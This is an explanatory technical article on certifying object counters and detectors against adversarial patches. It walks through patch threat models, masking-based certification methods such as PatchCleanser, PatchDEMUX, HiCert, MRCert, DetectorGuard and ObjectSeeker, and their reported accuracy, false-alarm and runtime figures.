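# Certified robustness of object counting against adversarial patches and other physical perturbations

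## How machines count objects, and what a certificate promises

Object counting means estimating how many objects of a given kind, such as people, cars or cells, appear in an image, a video or the output of another sensor. Most current systems use neural networks, which an attacker can manipulate without access to the computer they run on. For example, a printed pattern placed in front of the camera, called an adversarial patch, can change the reported number of people even though nobody has entered or left the scene. Research on certified robustness tries to counter such attacks with certificates, which are proofs that no alteration in a stated set can move a model's output beyond a stated limit. Most existing certificates are for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, or for detectors, which locate individual objects. Counting has had much less attention. *Bound Tightening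 Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (2024), which derives certified bounds for a crowd counter, describes recent work in the field as improving accuracy while ignoring certified robustness.

### Two ways to count

Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of the field since 2013, write down a formula for each of the two main designs. In the detection design, a network outputs a list of bounding boxes, each with coordinates, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system removes boxes that duplicate one another, drops those whose score does not exceed a threshold τ, and counts the rest:

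ĉ = |{k : score(B_k) > τ}|

The result is a whole number, and each unit corresponds to a place in the image that a person can inspect.

The other design never separates the objects. Annotators put a dot on each object in the training images, and the training procedure spreads each dot into a small Gaussian blob whose values sum to one. The network learns to produce the blobs directly from the image. Its output is a density map D, a grid in which a single cell may hold, say, 0.02 of a person, and the count is the sum over the grid:

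ĉ = Σ_x Σ_y D(x, y)

Density maps became the standard choice for crowds because people in a dense crowd overlap too much to box individually. Detection suits large, sparse or clearly bounded targets, according to *Count Anything* (2026). The paper also describes a third family of methods, which predict one point per object and count the points.

To change a count of boxes by one, a patch has to push a score across τ or disrupt the step that removes duplicates. A density map has no threshold, so small shifts in thousands of cells add up. A single cell can also take a very large value unless the network's last layer caps it.

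### Where a wrong count does harm

The attack literature most readily cites crowd safety as a use for counting. In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) warn that a falsified count might make stampedes and severe traffic accidents more likely. This harm is conjectural, since they report no such incident, but tests do show that the counters are vulnerable. On ShanghaiTech part A, a standard set of crowd photographs, a digital patch covering 0.07% of the image raised the mean absolute error of CSRNet, a density-map counter, from 68.20 people per image to 112.56. A patch covering 5.06% raised it to 463.53. A printed patch in a shopping mall pushed some counters' estimates far too high and others' towards zero.

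The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk because their failure could endanger lives. Perimeter monitoring depends on detecting people. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) lists video surveillance among the critical uses of detectors and cites two earlier teams whose members evaded detection by wearing a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern. A system that counts people inside a fence would miss anyone who evaded detection this way. Drones count crowds to help organisers manage their flow and to help responders estimate how many people a disaster has affected. *DroneVis* (2024), a software library for drones, includes a crowd counter for these purposes.

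The European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It does not require a proof of robustness. The law firm Garrigues reports that, after an amendment of July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Not every traffic counter will be covered. Recital 7 of the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reserves the term "safety function" for systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A counter that closes a tunnel when too many vehicles are inside plausibly qualifies, while one that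 only smooths the timing of traffic lights plausibly does not.

### What the attacker may change

A proof needs an exact description of the attack. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, give the usual one for patches. Let x be the clean image, an array of W × H pixels with C colour channels and values between 0 and 1. Let r be a mask of the same width and height that holds 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and let R be the set of masks that the attacker may choose from. The threat set is then every image of the form

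x' = x⊙r + x''⊙(1−r), with r in R and x'' arbitrary,

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. Outside the patch x' agrees with x exactly. Inside it, the attacker sets every pixel freely through x''. All the limits on the attacker sit in R, which fixes the number of patches, their shape, their size and their possible positions.

Even a modest R allows too many altered images to test one by one. In an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, a single square patch covering 1% of the area measures 100 × 100 pixels and has 901 × 901 = 811,801 possible positions. At each position, the attacker controls all three colour channels of 10,000 pixels.

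Much of the literature on adversarial examples uses a different set of allowed changes, in which the attacker may change every pixel but only slightly. Xiang and Mittal remark that such image-wide perturbations are hard to produce in the physical world, whereas anyone can print a patch and stick it to something. The patch model needs a size limit, because a patch that completely covers an object hides it from both machines and people, and no defence can be expected to recover it.

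A hiding attack, which Xiang and Mittal also call a false-negative attack, lowers a count by making a detector miss objects that are present. An appearing attack raises a count by making a detector or counter report objects that are absent. Research on certified detection has concentrated on hiding attacks because missing an object is more dangerous on the road than misclassifying it. A self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still brake, but one that fails to detect it will not. This reasoning applies poorly to counting. If a patch makes a detector label a bus as a lorry, the attack has hidden one bus and made one lorry appear, so both totals are wrong. Falsely reporting a crowd can also cause harm, for instance by triggering an evacuation.

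Both detection papers also classify patches by their position relative to the victim object. An over-patch lies on the object, like the printed T-shirt, a close-patch lies beside it, and a far-patch lies well away from it, perhaps on a wall at the other side of the frame. Earlier attacks had hidden objects even with far-patches. This is possible because each output of a deep network depends on a region of the input, called its receptive field. When that region is large, a small patch can corrupt most of the features that the network extracts.

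These classes describe a patch's position relative to one object. In a picture of forty people, the same patch may be over one person, close to three and far from the other thirty-six. A certificate for the total count must therefore account for all forty people at once, for every patch location that R allows.

### What a certificate adds to a test

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking it. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a crowd counter called MCNN on images that contained adversarial patches, a method known as adversarial training. Its mean absolute error fell from 229.54 to 188.32 against patches of 20 × 20 pixels, but rose from 110.20 to 121.26 on clean images. They measured this improvement against patches with the same attack method that had supplied the training patches. A different attack might cause larger errors, and the result doesn't establish an upper limit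 on them.

Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, note that several tested patch defences later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, and that these failures motivated certified defences. A certificate establishes that some property of the output holds for every x' in the threat set, including those no one has thought of, whereas a test establishes this only for the altered images that an attack algorithm happened to find.

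A proof can cover so many images without checking each one because it needs only a limit on the number of votes a patch can change. Salman and colleagues study a classifier that processes an image in vertical strips 19 pixels wide, one starting at each column, with the rest of the picture masked. Each strip produces one vote for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. An image 224 pixels wide produces 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, whatever its content and position. In the worst case, the attacker moves 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 100. If the winner leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that size can change the label.

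Such a proof can err only by failing to certify an image that is in fact robust. When the lead is 90 votes, the certificate fails, but there may still be no successful patch, because a real patch may be able to flip far fewer votes than the proof allows for. Certified figures are therefore lower bounds, and often low ones. With one of their larger models, Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against patches covering 2% of the pixels. The same model labelled 69.3% correctly without an attack. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence for classifiers, explains that a certified accuracy of 61.6% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels at any location means that no attacker with that patch can push accuracy below 61.6%. This figure is an average over the test images and applies to that shape and size of patch.

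### From a label to a count

For a counter, the natural thing to certify is a range. Write c(x) for the count that the system reports on image x. A certified count interval for x is a pair of limits [L, U] such that

L ≤ c(x') ≤ U for every x' in the threat set.

A valid interval always contains the clean count c(x), because the attacker may change nothing. The narrowest valid interval runs from the lowest count that any allowed patch can produce to the highest. Computing these two extremes exactly is usually infeasible, so practical methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the lowest count and a provable upper bound on the highest.

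Suppose a camera overlooks a square that holds 200 people, but many stand behind others and the counter reports 150. A certification method returns the interval [138, 171] for one patch covering 1% of the pixels at any location. The certificate is valid because the reported count will stay between 138 and 171 whatever the attacker prints on the patch. But it is useless for deciding whether the square has passed a safety limit of 180, because the true count lies outside the interval even without an attack. The interval only limits how far the patch can move the output, so the counter's ordinary accuracy has to be measured separately.

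How useful a certificate is to someone who needs a count depends on which inputs it covers, which property of the output it guarantees, and whether it can be computed without ground truth (the correct answer supplied by a human annotator).

R determines which attacks a certificate covers. If R contains only single squares, the proof does not extend to two patches or to a long thin strip of the same area. Xiang and colleagues' defence runs without any information about the patch, but their certification procedure still needs R, and they point out that nobody can certify robustness against an unbounded attacker.

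Similar proofs can guarantee different things about a model's output. Salman and colleagues certify a single label. Xiang and colleagues prove that a correctly labeled box will cover at least a set share of a given object. Xiang and Mittal accept either a partial detection or an alarm, which protects a vehicle but doesn't guarantee a count. Wu and colleagues' theorem for crowd counters bounds a probability concerning how much the highest cells of two density maps overlap, but this doesn't limit the sum. Even a proof about the sum doesn't establish which objects were counted. Owusu and Sheshappanavar give the example of ten apples among three tomatoes, where a model that finds seven apples and all three tomatoes reports ten, with an error of zero.

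*ObjectSeeker* certifies detections against ground-truth boxes drawn by annotators, so it can compute certified recall on a test set but cannot certify live footage, which has no annotations. The strip classifier's vote margin can be used to prove that a label cannot change without any annotations, which are needed only to check that the label is correct. A count interval can also be certified without annotations if the method derives L and U from the model's own outputs.

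An operator can also compute such an interval from an image that may already have been attacked, and it will contain the count that the system would have reported without the patch. This works because the patch threat set is symmetric. If x' differs from x only inside an allowed region, then x differs from x' only inside the same region, so x belongs to the threat set around x'. The attacker may still be able to make the interval very wide.

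## Certifying which kinds of object are present, by masking the image twice

The simplest useful count interval distinguishes zero objects from at least one. Certifying it requires a classifier that predicts whether a given kind of object is present, and a proof that no allowed patch can change its prediction. The system doesn't have to locate or separate any objects. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives such a proof for classifiers that assign one label to an image, and later work extends it to images that contain several kinds of object.

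### How double masking works

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier because it alters only the classifier's input images. It covers a square of the image with a mask, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions are chosen so that, wherever the threat set allows a patch, at least one mask hides the patch completely. At least one masked copy is therefore free of the attack, although which one is unknown.

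In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can start at 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 places along an axis. With six mask positions per axis, each mask must cover at least 193/6 = 32.2 starting places, or 33 in whole pixels. This is the stride, the distance from one mask to the next. To hide the patch from any of 33 consecutive starting places, a mask must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. This agrees with the formula that *PatchCURE* gives for PatchCleanser's masks, m = p + s − 1, where m is the side of the mask, p the side of the patch and s the stride. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one shifted back from 165 to stay inside the picture.

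Six positions on each axis give 36 masks, which form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. There are therefore 666 copies of the picture with one or two masks. Each mask covers 8.2% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. Two positions per axis would give 4 masks, but each would have to be 128 pixels wide and would hide about a third of the picture.

The classifier first labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If the label never changes, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this check, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. The check works because a mask that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels, so adding a second mask should not change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, the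 label may change when a second mask hides it.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, set out why this can amount to a proof. Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label y on all 666 masked copies of the clean picture x. An attacker adds a patch and produces x'. Let m be a mask that hides the patch, with values of 0 inside the mask and 1 outside. Every pixel that the attacker changed is now blank, so

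x' ⊙ m = x ⊙ m,

and the two pictures remain identical under any additional mask. The classifier therefore returns y on the copy of x' masked by m, and on every copy that combines m with another mask.

If the first-round labels all agree, they agree on y, because m produced y. If y is the majority label, any mask with a different label fails the second check, because adding m restores y. If y is a minority label, the masks with wrong labels fail for the same reason, while m passes because adding any second mask leaves y unchanged. PatchCleanser therefore returns y in all three cases, whatever the patch shows.

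On ImageNet, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal report that the defended classifier labels 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certifies 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Salman and colleagues' strip-voting classifier scored much lower on both measures for a patch of that size. Voting over narrow strips discards most of the context in a picture, while double masking leaves nearly all of it visible to the classifier.

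Certification depends heavily on how well the classifier tolerates missing regions, which training can improve. The usual method, Random Cutout, places two square masks at random on the training images. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduced Greedy Cutout, which searches for the pair of certification masks that causes the largest training loss and trains on that pair.

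### A yes/no question for each class

A street scene may contain cars, people and traffic lights at once, so one label cannot describe it. Multi-label classifiers score every class in a fixed list and report those whose score exceeds a threshold. PatchDEMUX treats each class as a separate yes/no classification and applies double masking to each one. The certificate for "car" holds if the classifier's prediction for that class is correct on every copy of the image with one or two masks, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Each run of the network scores all the classes, so the same masked copies can be used for the whole list.

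Precision is the share of reported classes that are present, and recall is the share of present classes that the model reports. To bound them, Jacob and colleagues sort the classes in each picture. TP is the number of present classes with a certificate, FN the number of present classes without one, and FP the number of absent classes without one. Then

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)

certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

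Both formulas assume the worst case, in which the attack hides every present class that lacks a certificate and makes every absent class that lacks one appear. Suppose a picture contains 3 of 80 classes, and certificates hold for 2 of the 3 present classes and 73 of the 77 absent ones. The certified recall is 2/3, and the certified precision is 2/6 because a patch might add four false classes to the two true ones.

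A single patch usually cannot do all this damage, because it can be in only one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner of a picture might hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top might hide the people. None of the three classes has a certificate, so the basic certified recall is zero, but no single patch can hide all three. For each class without a certificate, the location-aware procedure in PatchDEMUX records which masks take part in a failure. It then adds up these records across the classes and finds the mask with the highest total. One patch can hide at most that many of the classes present. In this example the total is two, so the certified recall rises to 1/3.

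This procedure limits how many classes can vanish but doesn't identify which ones remain, so it cannot guarantee the answer for the dog. It is better suited to certifying totals, and the same location-by-location counting also works for individual objects. The procedure applies only to a single patch, whereas the class-by-class certificates extend to several patches if their masks do.

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 pictures of everyday scenes from MS-COCO, which has 80 classes, and about 5,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC, which has 20. They assumed one patch covering at most about 2% of the picture and used 36 masks. The table reports average precision, which summarises precision over many thresholds, at recall levels of 25% and above.

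| Average precision (%) | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| PatchDEMUX, no attack | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| Certified, class by class | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Certified, location-aware | 44.9 | 56.0 |

Certified precision falls steeply as certified recall rises, which the average does not show. With the location-aware procedure on MS-COCO, certified precision is 95.7% at a certified recall of 25%, 56.0% at 50% and 26.4% at 75%. An operator who wants guarantees for most of the classes in view has to accept that a patch might also add many false ones. In tests without special training, certified average precision fell from 51.2% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 19.7% for one covering 8%.

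*Towards a Certifiably Robust Defense for Multi-label Classifiers Against Adversarial Patches*, a February 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, presented an earlier version. With an older type of network and a fixed threshold of 0.8, it achieved 47.36% certified precision and 38.55% certified recall on MS-COCO. Using the patch's location added about 4 points. These figures are easier to interpret than an average over thresholds because they describe one working system. On clean pictures, the defence lowered recall from 79.23% to 61.75% and raised precision from 88.07% to 92.67%.

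The defence is also slow. In the PatchDEMUX tests, the median time per image rose from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds with 36 masks. Using 16 masks cut the time to 1.9 seconds and lowered certified precision by at most 2 points. Using four cut it to 0.3 seconds but lowered certified precision substantially.

### When a mask hides the whole object

Most of the gap between clean and certified performance arises because two masks together can hide an object completely. If they cover the only dog in a picture, the classifier correctly predicts that the masked copy contains no dog. The certificate requires it to predict a dog in every masked copy, so the proof fails. Jacob and colleagues attribute the weaker results on MS-COCO partly to its many small objects.

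In the 224-pixel example, the masks must be able to hide any 32-pixel-square patch, so at least one mask will completely hide any object that fits inside a square of that size. No method could certify such an object from its own pixels, since a real patch could also cover it completely. But a 64-pixel mask also hides many larger objects that no allowed patch could cover, and two overlapping masks can blank out a strip of 97 by 64 pixels. When an object between these sizes can't be certified, the failure comes from the method of proof, and an attacker may have no way to exploit it.

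Certification is easier when an image contains many objects of the same class. Two masks may hide one pedestrian but not forty spread across a square, and the classifier only has to recognise one pedestrian to report that the class is present. Certification is therefore hardest for a scene with a single small object, such as one intruder at a fence.

### Warning of an attack instead of correcting it

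Double masking returns the correct label despite the patch, which researchers call certified recovery. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the system will warn whenever a patch has made its label wrong. (Here "detection" means noticing an attack, not locating objects.) This needs only one round of masks, in which the system compares the label of the unmasked picture with the labels of the 36 masked copies and warns if any differs.

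Suppose the classifier labels all 36 masked copies of the clean picture correctly. If a patch then makes the label of the unmasked picture wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the correct label, and the difference triggers the warning. The certificate depends on 36 copies instead of 666, so more pictures qualify. But a picture with even one wrong label among the 36 can't be certified, because an attacker may be able to put the patch under that copy's mask and make every other copy get the same wrong label.

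Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) address this gap with HiCert, in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. They observed that when the classifier gives a masked copy a wrong label, it usually does so with low confidence. HiCert certifies a clean picture if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below a threshold τ. In operation, it warns if any masked copy receives a different label from the unmasked picture, or the same label with a confidence below τ.

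This suffices because the mask that hides the patch produces the same copy as it would have without the attack. If that copy has the correct label, it disagrees with the false label of the unmasked picture, and HiCert warns. If it has a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, and HiCert warns whether that label differs from the unmasked picture's or matches it at low confidence.

With τ = 0.8 and a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, HiCert correctly labelled and certified 82.0% of the test pictures, compared with 69.3% for the simpler rule with the same classifier. The classifier labelled only 82.5% of the pictures correctly, so HiCert certified nearly all the correctly labelled ones. However, it also gave more false alarms, raising a warning on 48.6% of the clean pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0% for the simpler rule. HiCert's false alarm rate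 rose to 83.4% at τ = 0.9, and at τ = 1 it both certifies and warns about every picture. The share of test pictures that were labelled correctly, with a certificate and without a warning, was 42.4% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 69.3% for the simpler rule.

Zhou and colleagues defend this trade-off for safety-critical systems, and their attack tests partly support them. An uncertified picture need not be vulnerable, but with a 32-pixel patch, their attack evaded the simpler rule on almost all the ImageNet pictures that the rule could not certify. HiCert also missed fewer of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. At τ = 0.8, it gave no warning for 6.1% of misclassified clean pictures, compared with 37.9% under the simpler rule. Sending half of all correct answers to a person for checking might be feasible at a staffed checkpoint, but not for a camera that processes several frames a second.

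A warning also leaves the system without an answer. Anyone who can print a patch that disturbs some of the masked copies can keep the warning on. Certified detection does not prevent this, but recovery does for the pictures it covers.

### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

The certificates so far all start from a clean test picture with a known label. In use, a camera's picture may already contain a patch, and its label is unknown. The classifier's own prediction on that picture could replace the known label, with every two-mask copy required to match it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the copies cannot all match if a patch has changed the prediction, because the mask that hides the patch changes it back. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but the operator gets no certificate to confirm it.

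A useful certificate for a live picture has to show that no change within one patch region could alter the label that the system returns. Because the patch threat set is symmetric, such a certificate also covers the clean scene. The proof needs more masks, however, because the attacked picture already contains one patch and the proof must account for a second patch somewhere else.

MRCert first checks whether the prediction on the unmasked image stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert returns that prediction. If not, it looks for a single mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that prediction on the assumption that the mask hides the patch. If it finds none, it looks for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same when any two more are added, which would suggest two patches. If this also fails, it returns the original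 prediction.

MRCert then checks whether it can issue a certificate. If the unmasked prediction stayed the same under every pair of masks, it must also stay the same under every set of three. If MRCert needed one mask to recover the label, the prediction under that mask must stay the same when any three further masks are added. One of these can hide a hypothetical second patch, and the other two repeat the check that identified the label. To estimate performance in advance, Zhou and colleagues also define a test for clean pictures. If the model predicts the correct label under every set of four masks, MRCert will return that label and issue a certificate for both the clean picture and every version of it with one patch.

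Four masks of the size in the earlier example would hide up to a third of the picture, and choosing one to four masks from a set of 36 would produce 66,711 different copies. The four-mask test succeeded for 38.7% of clean ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, and for 15.6% with one 32 pixels wide. Strip voting could already certify live pictures, and a recent version reached 30.5% and 12.1% for the same patch sizes. But it labelled only 71.4% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.

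Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. Among the pictures where the patch had fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% with a 16-pixel patch and 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE, which uses two masks, certified none of them in either case, but 62.2% of its answers were correct under the larger patch, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. An operator must choose between a system that is right more often and one that can sometimes prove that the patch made no difference. As with a count interval, the certified answer can still be wrong if the classifier would have mislabelled the clean scene.

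### Certified zero and certified presence

A PatchDEMUX certificate limits the count of a class if the counter takes its answer from the classifier. Certified presence means that the count is at least one, with no upper limit, and certified absence means that it is zero. A class without a certificate has no useful lower or upper limit. A proof that at least twelve people are present has to concern individual objects, as it does in masked object detection.

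Absence is much easier to certify than presence. The workshop version's figures imply that for every 100 present classes with a certificate, there were about 159 present classes without one and 111 absent classes without one. Even if the average MS-COCO picture contained ten of the 80 classes, only about 6% of absences would be uncertified, compared with 61% of presences. The high threshold of 0.8 contributes to this difference because it makes the classifier report fewer classes. A lower threshold would make presence easier to certify and absence harder.

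These results don't yet provide certified zeros on live video. Jacob and colleagues compute their certificates from annotated test pictures. MRCert needs no annotations, and its conditions don't rule out yes/no questions, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only on classifiers that give each picture one label.

A certified zero also forces the system to miss a real object that enters the scene if the object fits inside the patch region. Suppose the certificate for "no person" holds on a picture of an empty yard, against any patch 32 pixels wide. The threat set includes every picture that differs from this one only inside a 32-pixel square, and in some of those pictures a real person is standing inside the square. The defended system must answer "no person" for all of them, whether the figure in the square is printed or real. In a frame of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of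 the area is 141 pixels wide, which is large enough to contain a distant pedestrian. An operator who relies on certified zeros therefore has to place the camera so that the smallest object of interest appears larger than the largest patch in the threat set.

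## Certifying that each object is detected, by masking the image

Two defences from Princeton University certify individual objects instead of classes. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, either detects a certified object or raises an alarm. ObjectSeeker, released in 2022 and formally published in 2023, has no alarm and always returns a list of boxes. It certifies considerably more objects than DetectorGuard. Both defences build on an existing detector. They address only hiding attacks, so neither limits how many false boxes a patch can add to a count.

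### Detecting the object or raising an alarm

DetectorGuard runs two networks on the same image. The first is an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN. It draws accurate boxes on clean images, but a patch can fool it. The second produces an objectness map, a grid marking where an object of any kind seems to be. This network is less accurate, but a patch can change only a limited part of its map. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

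The limit comes from small receptive fields. In BagNet-33, the network behind the map, each output cell depends on a square of only 33 × 33 pixels. If these squares are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can influence at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

cells along one axis. Xiang and Mittal resize pictures to 416 × 416 pixels, which gives a grid of 48 × 48 cells whose squares start about 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide therefore reaches at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 cells along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 cells in the grid.

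Each cell holds evidence for every class, and the system replaces negative values with zero. It slides a window of 8 × 8 cells across the grid, combines the evidence inside the window into a score for each class, and adds these scores to every cell that the window covers. For each cell it then keeps the highest total for any class other than "background", and marks the cell as occupied if that total exceeds a threshold. This step discards the class labels, so misclassifying a bicycle as a motorbike doesn't cause a false alarm.

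The system compares the map with the detector's output by clearing the occupied cells inside each box. It raises an alarm if the remaining cells include a dense cluster, but not if there are only a few scattered cells. A box over an empty part of the map does not raise an alarm either, because the weaker network misses many objects that the detector finds, so the system accepts the detector's output in those cases. This tolerance explains why the defence reduces precision so little on clean images. With YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, average precision fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%.

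DetectorGuard certifies an object if it meets two conditions. First, the detector must find the object correctly in the clean image. Second, for every patch location in the threat set, the occupied cells inside the object's true box must still form a cluster after the evidence in every cell the patch can reach is set to zero. If both hold, then for a patch at any of these locations, DetectorGuard either returns a box that covers at least part of the object or raises an alarm.

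A patch cannot push the evidence in a cell below zero, so the map of the attacked image contains at least the cluster that the second condition requires. If no box touches this cluster, it stays on the map and triggers the alarm. If a box does touch it, that box overlaps the object. This proof does not depend on how the attacker designed the patch, but it does not establish the box's class or how much of the object the box covers.

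False alarms are fairly rare. The rates below are the share of clean images that triggered one, at settings where the detector found 80% of the objects in VOC and KITTI (a set of road scenes) and 60% of those in MS-COCO.

| False alarms (% of clean pictures) | VOC | MS-COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Hypothetical detector with no errors | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

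The false-alarm rate depends on the detector as well as the map, since every object that the detector misses leaves occupied cells without a box. When Xiang and colleagues ran DetectorGuard with two newer detectors, YOLOR and Swin, they measured rates of 5.2% and 3.6% on VOC. Even 4% is high for a live counter, because a camera that processes 25 frames a second would average one false alarm a second if its frames resembled VOC pictures, though the alarms would probably come in runs because consecutive frames look alike. An attacker can also cause alarms deliberately, because the evidence in a cell has a lower limit but no upper limit.

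The share of objects with a certificate was low. Against a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 0.6% of the image, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certified 24.6% of VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was over the object. On MS-COCO the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. Replacing YOLOv4 with the hypothetical error-free detector raised the VOC figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, which shows that the weaker network was the main limit. The share was much higher for large objects, and about 60% of the dogs in VOC had a certificate against a close patch.

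### Looking at half the picture at a time

ObjectSeeker avoids this bottleneck by dropping the second network and running the ordinary detector on masked copies of the picture. Its masks are the same for a patch of any size or shape, whereas double masking, which protects a single label, needs masks fitted to the size of the patch. ObjectSeeker draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the picture at even intervals. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, one with each side hidden. This gives 4k masked copies, or 120 with the default of k = 30.

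For example, suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel picture has a 100 × 100 pixel patch covering columns 400 to 499 and rows 400 to 499. The lines are 33 pixels apart. The vertical lines at 429, 462 and 495 cut through the patch, so part of it stays visible whichever side the system hides. The line at 396 is just left of the patch, so hiding everything to its right removes the patch and leaves columns 0 to 395. Similarly, hiding everything to the left of the line at 528 leaves columns 528 to 999. The horizontal lines work the same way. Of the 120 copies, 54 contain none of the patch, and together they show the whole picture except a 132 × 132 pixel square around it.

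An object well away from this square appears whole in at least one clean copy. An object underneath the patch is harder to detect. If the patch is at the centre of a car 300 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, the detector has to recognise the car from a clean copy that shows at most a strip 96 pixels wide at one end, just under a third of the car.

The system cannot identify which copies are clean, so it collects the boxes from all of them. It also runs the detector on the unmasked picture. The boxes from this run, which Xiang and colleagues call base boxes, are usually the most accurate when there is no attack. The system accepts boxes from the masked copies, called masked boxes, only at high confidence. The minimum confidence was 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC. A lower minimum would certify more objects but also admit more false boxes.

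Without further processing, the output would be useless for counting, because the system may detect one motorbike in dozens of copies, sometimes whole and sometimes only its front wheel. ObjectSeeker removes duplicates using Intersection over Area (IoA). For two boxes a and b with the same class label,

IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|,

where the bars denote area. If the labels differ, the IoA is zero. The more common measure, Intersection over Union (IoU), divides the shared area by the area that the two boxes cover together. If a masked box covers the front half of a motorbike and a base box covers all of it, their IoU is only 0.5, but the IoA of the masked box with the base box is 1. IoA therefore recognises a box around part of an object as a duplicate of a box around the whole.

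Pruning first discards every masked box whose IoA with some base box exceeds a threshold τ, 0.6 by default (unrelated to the confidence thresholds in earlier sections). On a clean image, this usually removes nearly all the masked boxes and leaves the base boxes as the answer. When a patch has hidden an object from the detector, the object has no base box, so its masked boxes remain. Pruning then groups the remaining boxes into clusters, linking two boxes when about 90% of one lies inside the other, and replaces each cluster with the union of its boxes. The final output consists of the base boxes and these unions.

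### Why a good masked box survives

An attacker who knows the defence can interfere with the pruning. The patch is fully visible in the unmasked picture and at least partly visible in many of the masked copies, so the attacker may be able to create base boxes and masked boxes that cause the pruning to delete the correct ones. The proof has to hold for any boxes the attacker creates.

Let b_gt be the true box of an object, drawn by an annotator. Take one allowed patch location and a mask that hides the patch completely there. Let b_m be a box with the correct label that the detector finds on the masked copy. The object is certified for that location if

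(|b_m|·τ − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T,

where T is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. Xiang and colleagues prove that the final output then contains a correctly labelled box that covers more than a share T of the object's true box. They call this property IoA robustness.

Because the mask hides every pixel that the attacker can change, the detector finds b_m with or without the patch. The first pruning step then has two possible cases.

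If b_m survives, its overlap with the object is |b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt|. Since τ is at most 1, this overlap is at least as large as the numerator in the test, so b_m covers more than a fraction T of the object.

If some base box b_b removes b_m, the two boxes must share an area greater than τ·|b_m|. At most |b_m outside b_gt| of that shared area lies off the object. The rest lies on it, so

|b_b ∩ b_gt| > τ·|b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt|.

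Dividing by |b_gt| shows that b_b also covers more than a share T of the object. Base boxes always appear in the final output, and the second pruning step can only enlarge a surviving box, so the box still covers at least as much of the object. This completes the proof for one location.

Suppose an object has an area of 5,000 pixels and the detector finds a masked box of 2,500 pixels entirely inside it. With τ = 0.6, the bound is 2,500 × 0.6 / 5,000 = 0.3, so some box in the output will cover more than 30% of the object, although the masked box covers half of it. If 600 of the masked box's pixels lie outside the object, the bound falls to (1,500 − 600) / 5,000 = 0.18. If 1,500 lie outside, the bound is zero and the masked box can't be used to certify the object.

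To certify the object against a whole threat set, the procedure repeats the test for every allowed patch location. The mask and box may differ between locations, but the certificate fails if any location has no good box.

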